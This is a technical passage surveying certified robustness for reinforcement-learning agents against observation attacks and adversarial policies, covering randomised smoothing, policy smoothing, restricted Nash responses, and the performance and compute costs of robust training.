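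## What certificates for trained policies cover

A certificate is a bound on the harm that any allowed attack can do to the particular network a developer releases. Training towards an equilibrium does not provide one. Most published certificates for reinforcement-learning agents rely on randomised smoothing, a technique from image classification, and most cover attacks that falsify what the agent observes.

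### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$, a function that gives an image $x$ a label. They use it to build a second classifier $g$, which works as follows:

1. Make many copies of $x$ and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel.
2. Run $f$ on each noisy copy.
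3. Return the label that $f$ gives most often.

A small change to $x$ barely alters the distribution of its noisy copies, so it rarely alters the most common label. Suppose $f$ gives the winning label to a share $p_A$ of the copies and the runner-up to a share $p_B$. Then $g$ returns the same label for every image closer to $x$ than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

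where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Distance here is Euclidean: the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is $1.28\sigma$.

The proof uses the $f$ most favourable to an attacker among all those that produce the observed shares. With two labels, this is a classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. A change of length $d$ lowers its share for the winning label from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$, and no other $f$ that produces the observed shares gives a lower value. The label is safe as long as this value stays above one half. The proof doesn't depend on the internal structure of $f$, so it works for neural networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two shares alone.

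Nobody can calculate the shares exactly for a neural network, so the guarantee relies on sampling and holds at a stated confidence level. It applies to $g$, not $f$. A change of length 1 can move one value in an image from its minimum to its maximum. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one smoothed classifier was provably right on 49 per cent of images under any change of length below 0.5, and right on 67 per cent without an attack. For changes of length up to 3, the best certified accuracy was 12 per cent.

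### From one decision to a whole episode

An agent makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and each one affects the situations it meets later. *CROP* begins with single decisions. It averages the agent's action values $Q(s,a)$ over noisy copies of the state and rescales them to lie between 0 and 1. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two highest averages, the preferred action stays the same for any false observation within a distance of

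$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right)$$

For averages of 0.7 and 0.5, this is $0.26\sigma$. Adding more noise doesn't always help, because it also tends to bring the averages closer together.

If the environment is deterministic, *CROP* can turn these radii into a lower bound on the total reward. At each state, it lists every action that a permitted false observation might trigger. It then follows every branch and takes the lowest total reward as the bound. For some agents, this bound equalled the reward measured under an actual attack over a wide range of perturbation sizes. In the video game Pong, however, the bound was above zero only for small amounts of noise and small perturbations.

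Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward directly and allow individual actions to change. The victim adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation and then acts on the result. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta_t$ at each step $t$ and may divide a total allowance $B$ over the episode in any way that satisfies

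$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \leq B$$

If the noisy victim wins with probability at least $p$ when nobody attacks, it wins under attack with probability at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\right)$$

A victim that normally wins 95 per cent of games is therefore guaranteed to win at least 74 per cent if $B = \sigma$ and at least 36 per cent if $B = 2\sigma$. For games with a range of scores, Kumar and colleagues apply the bound to the probability of exceeding each score and add up the results.

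The formula is the same as for images, but the proof is harder. An attacker can infer some of the earlier noise from the victim's actions and use it to choose later perturbations, so the perturbed observations no longer follow a shifted Gaussian distribution. Kumar and colleagues prove that adapting in this way gives no advantage in the worst case. The worst-case attacker puts all of $B$ into one number in the first observation.

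*CROP* has a bound of the same form for percentiles of the return. If each of $H$ perturbations has length at most $\varepsilon$, their total length is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$. When $\varepsilon\sqrt{H} = \sigma$, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the noisy policy's return without an attack. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, object that *CROP* considers only attackers who do not adapt. This matters little for the percentile bound, because Kumar and colleagues' theorem with $B = \varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ gives the same result for attackers who adapt.

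Kumar and colleagues computed each certificate from 10,000 episodes, at 95 per cent confidence. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in a version of Pong that ends after one goal, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average was higher than an undefended agent's measured average under a practical attack. They obtained no useful certificate for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side scores 21 goals. The bound has to allow for games in which one early perturbation ruins everything that follows, whereas losing a point in Pong has little effect on the next.

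The number of test episodes also limits what a certificate can guarantee. If a victim wins all 10,000 test episodes, its true win rate is at least 99.97 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Even for this victim, the guaranteed win rate falls to one half at $B = 3.4\sigma$.

Later work has improved the bounds or changed what they measure. Mu and colleagues search for the worst distribution of episodes within a given statistical distance of the normal one, and get higher bounds than Kumar and colleagues, especially in the video game Freeway. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies specifically for large certified radii and reports up to twice the certified return of its baselines. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that penalises unreliable returns. In their experiments,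 training the agent to avoid risk raised the certified bound at first, then lowered it as the agent became too cautious. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, certify that the agent stays safe, since an agent can earn a high total reward and still make a dangerous mistake.

### Why these bounds do not cover an adversarial policy

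A hostile agent can change the victim's observation by far more than a norm-bounded attack can. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, trains four agents to reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid. Each agent sees a small window of cells, and one layer of its observation marks a cell 1 if it contains another agent and 0 if not. The paper's attacks change each entry by at most 0.2, but when a neighbour takes one ordinary step within the window, one entry drops from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1. Ahmed therefore describes adversarial policies as "a different threat model from ours".

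Raising the limit would not help much. In *Sumo Humans*, an opponent that shifts each of the 24 numbers describing its joints by 0.5 for 100 steps produces a total change of $0.5 \times \sqrt{2400} \approx 24.5$. To guarantee a win rate of one half against a change of this size, even the victim with a perfect record would need noise with $\sigma \approx 7$, about 14 times the shift in each number. Noise that large would hide most of the opponent's movements from the victim.

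The proof also breaks down, because it requires the environment to respond to the victim's actions in the same way with and without an attack. Let $\eta_t$ be the difference between the observation the victim acts on and the true one, and let $\varphi$ be the density of the smoothing noise. The probability of a complete record of an episode under attack, divided by its probability without an attack, is

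$$\prod_t \frac{P'(s_t \mid \text{past})}{P(s_t \mid \text{past})} \times \prod_t \frac{\varphi(\eta_t - \delta_t)}{\varphi(\eta_t)}$$

where $P$ gives the normal probability of each new state and $P'$ the probability under attack. If the attacker only falsifies observations, $P' = P$ and the first product is 1. Kumar and colleagues' bound comes entirely from the second product, which compares two Gaussian distributions. An adversarial policy leaves $\delta_t = 0$, so the second product is 1 and the whole attack sits in the first. Noise on the victim's observations does nothing to limit this product, which is infinite if the opponent brings about a state that never occurs in normal play.

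A guarantee that the victim's action stays the same can be undesirable. A self-driving car should brake for a real pedestrian in the road but not for a false image of one, and the two observations may be identical. A policy that keeps the same action over a large radius ignores real changes of that size as well as false ones.

### Attacks that a certificate can cover

Policy smoothing does cover an opponent that the victim can see but that doesn't affect the victim's movement or rewards. Strange behaviour by such an opponent has the same effect as a false observation, and $B$ is the largest total change it can cause in the victim's observations. Judging by the sumo calculation, the certificate is useful only if just a few numbers in the observation describe the opponent and it can't change them much.

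Mu and colleagues also certify agents against an attacker who changes a limited number of the victim's actions. The victim defends itself by sometimes choosing a different action at random. The main experiment used Cartpole. The certificate applies directly to the special game in which a second agent either lets the victim's action through or replaces it, provided that the second agent replaces only a few actions per episode.

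Random actions help here because they add randomness at the same place as the attack. The same idea gives a certificate against brief adversarial policies, although none of these papers derives it. Suppose the benign policy takes every available action with probability at least $b$ in every state, and the attacker controls the other agent for at most $k$ steps per episode. If the record of an episode includes the other agent's actions, the environment's probabilities cancel, so no episode is more than $b^{-k}$ times as likely under attack as in normal play. The victim's expected return under attack is therefore at least its average return over the worst $b^k$ share of normal episodes.

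With $b = 0.1$ and $k = 2$, this is the worst 1 per cent, which a developer can estimate from recorded games without training an attacker. With $k = 5$ it is the worst one in 100,000, so the bound is uninformative for an opponent that lies on the floor for hundreds of steps. The value bound derived earlier covers an attacker who gets control at random with a small attack budget, and subtracting that bound from the victim's value against the benign policy also gives a certificate.

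A certificate can also apply to a limited number of corrupted messages instead of a limited distance. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) addresses teams whose members receive hostile messages. A simple voting scheme shows how a guarantee is possible. Suppose an agent receives nine messages, of which at most two are corrupted. It works out a recommended action from each of the 36 pairs of messages and follows the majority. Two corrupted messages affect 15 pairs. So if at least 34 pairs recommend the same action, at least 19 of them would have done so without the attack, which is still a majority.

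This guarantee holds however extreme the corrupted messages are. It covers a hijacked teammate only if that teammate can affect the outcome through messages alone. A teammate that can also block a doorway, for example, can lower the team's reward even when every loyal agent's actions are unchanged.

Smoothing for cooperative teams extends the original certificate to several victims, but the attack it covers is still a false observation. In *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), each agent has its own certified radius in each state, and the smallest one determines the team's radius. Ahmed uses the radius as a training target. The success rate under the worst attack tested rose from 2.5 per cent for the original policy to 77.5 per cent, though ordinary training on perturbed observations accounted for most of this gain, reaching 59.2 per cent.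 These rates are measured rather than guaranteed. Ahmed points out that the certificate applies to a smoothed version of the policy, while the deployed agents run without the noise.

### Exact best responses

*CROP*'s tree search branches over the actions that a false observation might trigger. A search that branches over the other agent's actions instead can certify a victim against every adversarial policy. Kuhn poker is small enough to search this way by hand.

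The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player pays one chip and receives one card. The first player either bets another chip or checks, and after a check the second player has the same choice. A player who faces a bet either folds or pays a chip to call. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

Suppose the victim plays second, bets or calls only with the king, and otherwise checks or folds. The attacker can't see the victim's card, so it must choose one action for each of its own cards, averaging the payoff over the two cards the victim may hold. If the attacker checks and the victim bets, the attacker does best to fold, because the victim bets only with the king.

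| Attacker's card | Average chips won by betting | Average chips won by checking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −0.5 | −1 | Bet |
| Queen | −0.5 | 0 | Check |
| King | +1 | +1 | Either |

The best response wins $(-0.5 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/6$ of a chip per hand, which is the victim's exact exploitability. The second player's equilibrium policy guarantees a gain of 1/18 of a chip per hand, so the lowest attainable exploitability is −1/18. The victim's worst case is therefore 2/9 of a chip per hand worse than the equilibrium policy's.

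The calculation covers six deals with five possible betting sequences each, or 30 endings. With $m$ actions per turn and $T$ turns, the number of sequences grows roughly as $m^T$. When both players see the whole state, sequences that lead to the same state can share one entry, but a 19-by-19 Go board still has about $10^{172}$ arrangements of stones.

Exact calculation can still work for games much larger than toy examples. In 2011, Michael Johanson and colleagues exploited the structure of two-player limit Texas hold'em to compute exact best responses, even though the game has more than $10^{17}$ states. The victim can be a neural network, because the calculation needs only its action probabilities at each decision. The simulated robots are harder because their positions are continuous and so can't all be listed.

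A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, but assuming an attacker more powerful than the real one can give an upper bound without an exact solution. In the poker example, an attacker who sees the victim's card wins 1/3 of a chip per hand, so the victim's exploitability is at most 1/3, which is twice the true figure.

Another way is to propose an upper bound $W(s)$ on what the attacker can gain from each state and then check it. With the attacker's reward $r_\alpha$ and transition rule $P_\alpha$ from the single-agent problem, the bound is valid if

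$$W(s) \geq r_\alpha(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_\alpha(s' \mid s,a)\,W(s')$$

for every state $s$ and action $a$. If the inequality fails by at most $e$ anywhere, adding $e/(1-\gamma)$ to $W$ repairs it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 adds a full point to the bound. A developer could use a trained value network as $W$, but checking it only on sampled states would not give a certificate, because the attacker might find a state where it fails.

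| Method | Attack covered | Quantity bounded | Main assumptions | Largest environment tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | Falsified image | Label | Limited Euclidean change; noise on the image | ImageNet |
| *CROP*, action radius | Falsified observation | Victim's action | Limited change per step; averaged action values | Atari games |
| *CROP*, tree search | Falsified observations | Total reward | As above; deterministic environment | Atari games |
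| Policy smoothing (Kumar and colleagues) | Falsified observations, adaptive attacker | Expected total reward | Limited total change; noise at every step | Atari games; no useful bound for full Pong |
| *ReCePS*, action version | Changes to the victim's own actions | Expected total reward | Few changes; victim sometimes acts at random | Cartpole in the main experiment |
| Smoothed path finding (Ahmed) | Falsified observation of one agent | That agent's action | Noise on the observation, absent in deployment | Four agents on an 8-by-8 grid |
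| Exact best response | Any policy of the other agent | Exploitability | Known rules; finite game small enough to search | Two-player limit Texas hold'em |

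## What robustness costs the victim

A victim trained against the worst-case attacker may perform worse with the benign partners it usually meets. The developer chooses how strong an attacker to train against by setting the attack budget $\epsilon$, the probability that the attacker rather than the benign policy picks the other agent's action. The developer has to set $\epsilon$ before training, usually without knowing how much control a real attacker will have.

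### The best policy for each budget

Suppose the benign opponent in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. Without an attack, the victim should always play paper, which wins every round. An attacker who gets control will then play scissors, so the victim averages $(1-\epsilon) - \epsilon = 1 - 2\epsilon$.

The victim can protect itself by sometimes playing rock. If it moves a small share $x$ of its play from paper to rock, it gives up $x$ against the benign opponent, because rock only ties with rock. It gains $2x$ against scissors, because a loss becomes a win. The change is worthwhile if $2\epsilon x > (1-\epsilon)x$, which means $\epsilon > 1/3$. Once rock's share reaches one third, the attacker can do just as well with paper as with scissors, and adding more rock no longer helps. With one third rock and two thirds paper, the victim averages $2/3$ against rock and $-1/3$ against either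 of the other moves. Its value is

$$(1-\epsilon)\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} - \epsilon\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3} - \epsilon$$

To do better against the attacker, the victim must also play scissors, which loses to rock. The uniform policy's value is 0 at every budget. Switching fully to it lowers the victim's value by $2/3$ against the benign opponent and raises it by $1/3$ against the attacker, so it's worthwhile only if $\epsilon > 2/3$.

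The more protection the victim already has, therefore, the more it must give up in ordinary play for each further improvement in the worst case. The first step gives up a third of a point in ordinary play and improves the worst case by two thirds, whereas the second gives up two thirds and improves the worst case by only one third.

The next table shows what each policy earns if the developer has guessed the budget wrongly.

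| Actual budget | Always paper | One third rock, two thirds paper | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.13 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.33 | 0 |

A developer who expects a weak attacker and chooses paper loses 1 point per round, relative to the best policy, if the attacker has full control. A developer who expects full control and chooses the uniform policy loses just as much if nobody attacks. The middle policy never loses more than $1/3$, whether the attacker is stronger or weaker than expected, and no other policy has a smaller maximum loss. Small errors in estimating the attacker's budget often make no difference, because the same policy is best for every budget between $1/3$ and $2/3$.

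### Restricted Nash responses

Poker researchers studied almost the same problem, but their aim was to exploit an opponent's habits without losing badly if they had misjudged the opponent. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposed the restricted Nash response, which assumes that the opponent follows a fixed strategy with probability $p$ and otherwise plays as well as possible. At $p = 1$ the result is a best response to the fixed strategy, and at $p = 0$ it is an equilibrium strategy. In a one-round game, this is Liu and colleagues' attack model with $p = 1-\epsilon$ and the benign policy as the fixed strategy.

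Longer games separate the two models. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines the restricted Nash response with a single random draw at the start of the game, which only the opponent sees. The draw settles whether the opponent is restricted or free for the whole game. The victim then maximises

$$(1-\epsilon)\,V(\pi_\nu, \beta) + \epsilon \min_{\pi_\alpha} V(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha)$$

For any $\epsilon$ below 1, the solution has the highest value in ordinary play, against $\beta$, among all policies whose worst case is at least as good. If another such policy did better against $\beta$, its weighted sum would be higher than the maximum. Each such $\epsilon$ therefore gives an efficient compromise between ordinary play and the worst case.

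Liu and colleagues instead toss the coin again at every step. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses a similar form for poker. The restricted player mixes the fixed and free strategies at each information set, meaning each decision point that the player can tell apart from others.

Neither kind of mixing is always worse for the victim. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, an attacker who needs to control two given consecutive steps can do so in 10 per cent of games with one toss per game, but in only 1 per cent with one toss per step. One toss per step is worse for the robot on the ledge, because over ten steps the attacker can push it in 65 per cent of games, compared with 10 per cent with one toss per game.

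The victim can also learn more when control lasts for a whole game. Take two rounds of the rock-paper-scissors example with $\epsilon = 0.4$. With a new toss each round, the victim can guarantee an average of only $2/3 - 0.4 \approx 0.27$ per round, or 0.53 in total. With one toss for both rounds, it can guarantee 0.87:

1. In the first round, it plays rock with probability $1/3$ and paper with probability $2/3$.
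2. If the opponent shows rock, it plays paper in the second round.
3. If the opponent shows anything else, the attacker must be in control, so it plays uniformly in the second round.

An attacker can hide by playing rock in the first round, but this gives the victim an average of $2/3$ before the attacker wins the second round. A developer who thinks one partner in ten is hostile should therefore train with one toss per game. Someone worried about a hijacker who repeatedly loses and regains control should use one toss per step.

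Johanson and colleagues tested their method in two-player Texas hold'em. Their strategies were substantially more robust than best responses and still exploited the suspected habit. This fits the example above, where the first step towards safety required the smallest sacrifice.

The benign policy is itself a guess, and the developer may have little data on it. Johanson and Bowling addressed this problem in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* for opponents known only from past games. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* lets the agent change its strategy between hands as it counts the opponent's actions, and ties the size of $p$ to the agent's confidence. When $\epsilon$ is fixed in advance, a wrong benign policy can do as much harm as a wrong budget. For example, a victim that always plays paper because it expects its partner to play rock will lose every round if the partner actually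 plays scissors, even without an attack.

### A wrong budget in RoboSumo

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong budget in their robot wrestling game. They trained victims for budgets of 0.3, 0.7 and 1, using an attacker that learns much faster than the victim, and then attacked each victim at each budget. The table gives the attacker's score, so lower is better for the victim.

| Victim's training | Attack budget 0.3 | Attack budget 0.7 | Attack budget 1 |
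|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Budget 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Budget 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| No defence | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Training for the right budget gives the best result in every column, but any of the three budgets is much better than none. Underestimating the attacker does more harm than overestimating it. A victim trained for a budget of 0.3 gives a full-control attacker 0.21 more than the best victim does, while a victim trained for full control gives a weak attacker only 0.06 more. The victim trained for 0.7 is never more than 0.03 from the best, like the middle policy in rock-paper-scissors. Liu and colleagues give no error bars for these scores, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 may be noise.

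In a match between identical robots, a full-control attacker can copy the victim's policy and score 0.5 on average. No defence can keep the best possible attacker below that score, so the 0.50 in the bottom right of the defended rows means either that the victim was close to optimal or that the attack was too weak to do better.

The table has no column for an attack budget of zero. Overtraining for an attack should harm performance most when nobody attacks, so the small penalty of 0.06 doesn't show that preparing for full control does little harm in ordinary matches.

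### Choosing among several policies

A developer doesn't have to settle on one compromise if the victim plays many games and can learn from the results. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, train a small set of policies and let the victim choose among them after release. The networks stay frozen, and only the probability of choosing each one changes.

In rock-paper-scissors, the set could be the three pure moves. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the victim soon settles on paper and its average payoff approaches 1. Whatever the opponents play, the three moves' payoffs add up to zero in every round, so at least one move averages 0 or more. A victim that does almost as well as the best of the three therefore averages at least about 0 in the long run. No single frozen policy can guarantee both results.

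The victim chooses its policy with EXP3, a standard algorithm for repeated decisions in which only the chosen option's reward is visible. Before each episode, it draws a policy according to its current weights. After the episode, it raises the weights of policies that have earned high rewards. It divides each observed reward by the probability of having drawn that policy, so that it doesn't undervalue policies it rarely tries.

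Liu, Deng and colleagues measure success by regret, the gap between the victim's total reward and that of the best single policy in hindsight. With $K$ policies, $T$ episodes and $H$ steps per episode, each step worth between 0 and 1, they prove that the expected regret per episode is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K \log K}{T}} + \mathrm{Gap}$$

The gap is the largest advantage that any policy outside the set has over the best policy in the set, against any one attacker. The first term shrinks slowly with experience. With five policies, it exceeds the maximum possible return for the first 32 episodes and is still 20 per cent of that maximum after 800, so an attacker who needs to cause only one car crash would not be deterred.

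To keep the gap small, the training method looks for non-dominated policies. A set of policies dominates another policy if some random mix of the set does at least as well against every attacker, so adding that policy would not help. The method starts with one policy and repeatedly adds the one with the largest advantage over the existing set. It trains each new policy alongside the attacker against which that policy most improves on the existing set, rather than the attacker that hurts the victim most.

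With exact optimisation, this method reaches any chosen gap after finitely many additions. In practice, the search uses PPO and may miss a better policy, so not finding one doesn't prove that the gap is small. Liu, Deng and colleagues also show that no algorithm can guarantee low regret against all possible policies in every problem, and that some problems with just two states and two actions need a large set of policies. They therefore restrict the victim to a fixed set and test how large that set has to be.

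A set of five policies was enough to beat the best of three earlier robust training methods in 19 of 20 comparisons, which covered four simulated walking tasks, each without an attack and under four kinds of attack. The clearest gain was in Walker2d, a two-legged robot. Without an attack, its reward was 6,319, compared with 4,178 for the best earlier result. Under PA-AD, which the paper describes as the strongest attack available, its reward was 5,803, compared with 2,722. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, the improvements under PA-AD were smaller than the standard deviation between episodes. Sets of three policies did nearly as well as sets of five, and the victim found the best policy in the set within about 800 episodes. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the method also earned more on average than two of the earlier methods when the attack switched on and off.

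All of these attacks falsify the victim's observations. The selection rule uses only the total reward of each episode, so its regret bound relative to the policies in the set should also hold against a hostile opponent. However, the set may contain no policy that works against a robot lying on the floor. A developer would have to train the set against adversarial policies, which Liu, Deng and colleagues did not try.

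### Whether the game or the training causes the loss

The rules of rock-paper-scissors prevent any policy from averaging 1 against an opponent that always plays rock and 0 against the worst attacker. A robust agent may also lose performance because training missed a better policy.

In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) study a setting designed to remove the first cause. Their attacker can make small changes to the victim's observations, but none that would change the best action. In this setting, one policy is optimal both with and without an attack, so robustness should not reduce the victim's performance when there is no attack. They compare standard training with training against the strongest attacker on four simulated walking tasks.

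| Task | Standard, no attack | Robust, no attack | Standard, worst attack | Robust, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

Robust training reduced the ordinary return by between 32 and 72 per cent. Li, Lv and colleagues attribute this loss to the training process. Both methods follow the gradient of a value and can stop wherever that gradient is zero, even if a much better policy exists elsewhere. A worst-case attacker creates many more of these stopping points, often at policies that are robust but have low returns.

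One odd result supports this explanation. The robust Hopper agent earned 3,156 under one of the attacks, well above the 2,101 it earned without an attack. False observations can only help an agent whose policy has plenty of room for improvement.

Liu, Deng and colleagues' results for older robust methods, on the same four tasks and with the same attack limits, also suggest that such large losses are avoidable. Without an attack, the best of these methods earned 3,616 in Hopper, 6,289 in HalfCheetah and 5,596 in Ant, more than Li, Lv and colleagues' standard agents did. The comparison is rough because the two groups' training set-ups may differ.

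Li, Lv and colleagues' remedy, BARPO, adjusts the attacker's strength during training instead of always using the strongest attacker. It consistently outperformed plain worst-case training. Something similar might help against adversarial policies, but the assumption that lets a victim become robust without losing performance doesn't hold there, because a hostile agent changes the situation and with it the victim's best action.

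### When both can improve

Guo and colleagues report that PATROL, which trains both players towards an equilibrium, improved both robustness and general performance. They tested general performance against previously published agents in five games. In all ten pairings, these agents won less often against PATROL's policies than against policies from self-play. In *Kick and Defend*, the published agent for player 1 won 12 per cent of games against PATROL and 52 per cent against self-play. In *Sumo Ants*, the differences were only one percentage point.

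This result is compatible with a trade-off between robustness and performance, because a better training method can improve both when a self-play policy is exploitable and mediocre. To measure any performance lost to robustness, Guo and colleagues would have had to compare PATROL's policy with one trained specifically to beat the published agents. A best response to those agents would do at least as well against them as PATROL's policy does, and might do much better.

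Retraining a victim against known attackers can make it better at resisting them but worse against ordinary opponents. Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner, for example, lost more games to the ordinary blocker.

Robustness doesn't reduce the victim's performance against ordinary opponents if the benign policy is part of an equilibrium, because the victim's equilibrium policy is then both the safest available and a best response to ordinary play. The loss may also be small if the victim can recognise an attack in time. Ordinary blockers in *You Shall Not Pass* don't lie down, so a runner could in principle learn a separate response to one that does, without changing how it runs past the others. Some loss is unavoidable when the victim has to act before it can tell an attacker from an ordinary opponent and the best actions against them differ.

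### What the training costs

The defences also differ in how much computation they need. The reported figures come from different tasks and machines, so each can be compared only with its own baseline.

| Defence | Reported cost | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fast attacker and slow victim (Liu and colleagues) | 30 million steps | Self-play, also 30 million steps |
| PATROL, *You Shall Not Pass* | 41.5 hours | Self-play, 24 hours |
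| PATROL, *Sumo Humans* | 30 hours | Self-play, 18 hours |
| Set of non-dominated policies (Liu, Deng and colleagues) | About twice the running time | Earlier robust training methods |
| Nine rounds of retraining in Go (Tseng and colleagues) | 282 GPU-days for victims, 5,114 for attackers | None given |

Guo and colleagues report that PATROL takes, on average, about 1.8 times as much computation as self-play, although the two games in the table average about 1.7. In Go, most of the computation went into searching for attacks. PATROL and the fast-attacker method avoid some of that work by training the attacker and victim together.

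The fast attacker takes little compute because it learns alongside the victim and never has to find a complete best response. Liu and colleagues also analyse a version of their defence that computes a best response before every update of the victim. If each one took 20 million steps, as training an attacker against a finished victim did in their experiments, 100 updates would take 2 billion steps.

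In theory, the comparison is reversed. With exact best responses, the number of victim updates needed to bring average exploitability within $\delta$ of the minimum grows as $1/\delta^2$, so halving $\delta$ takes four times as many updates. With the fast attacker, the step sizes that Liu and colleagues use in their convergence proof imply that the number grows as $1/\delta^{10}$, so halving $\delta$ takes about a thousand times as many. A run of 30 million steps may still produce a robust victim, but the developer has to attack the victim to confirm that it is robust.
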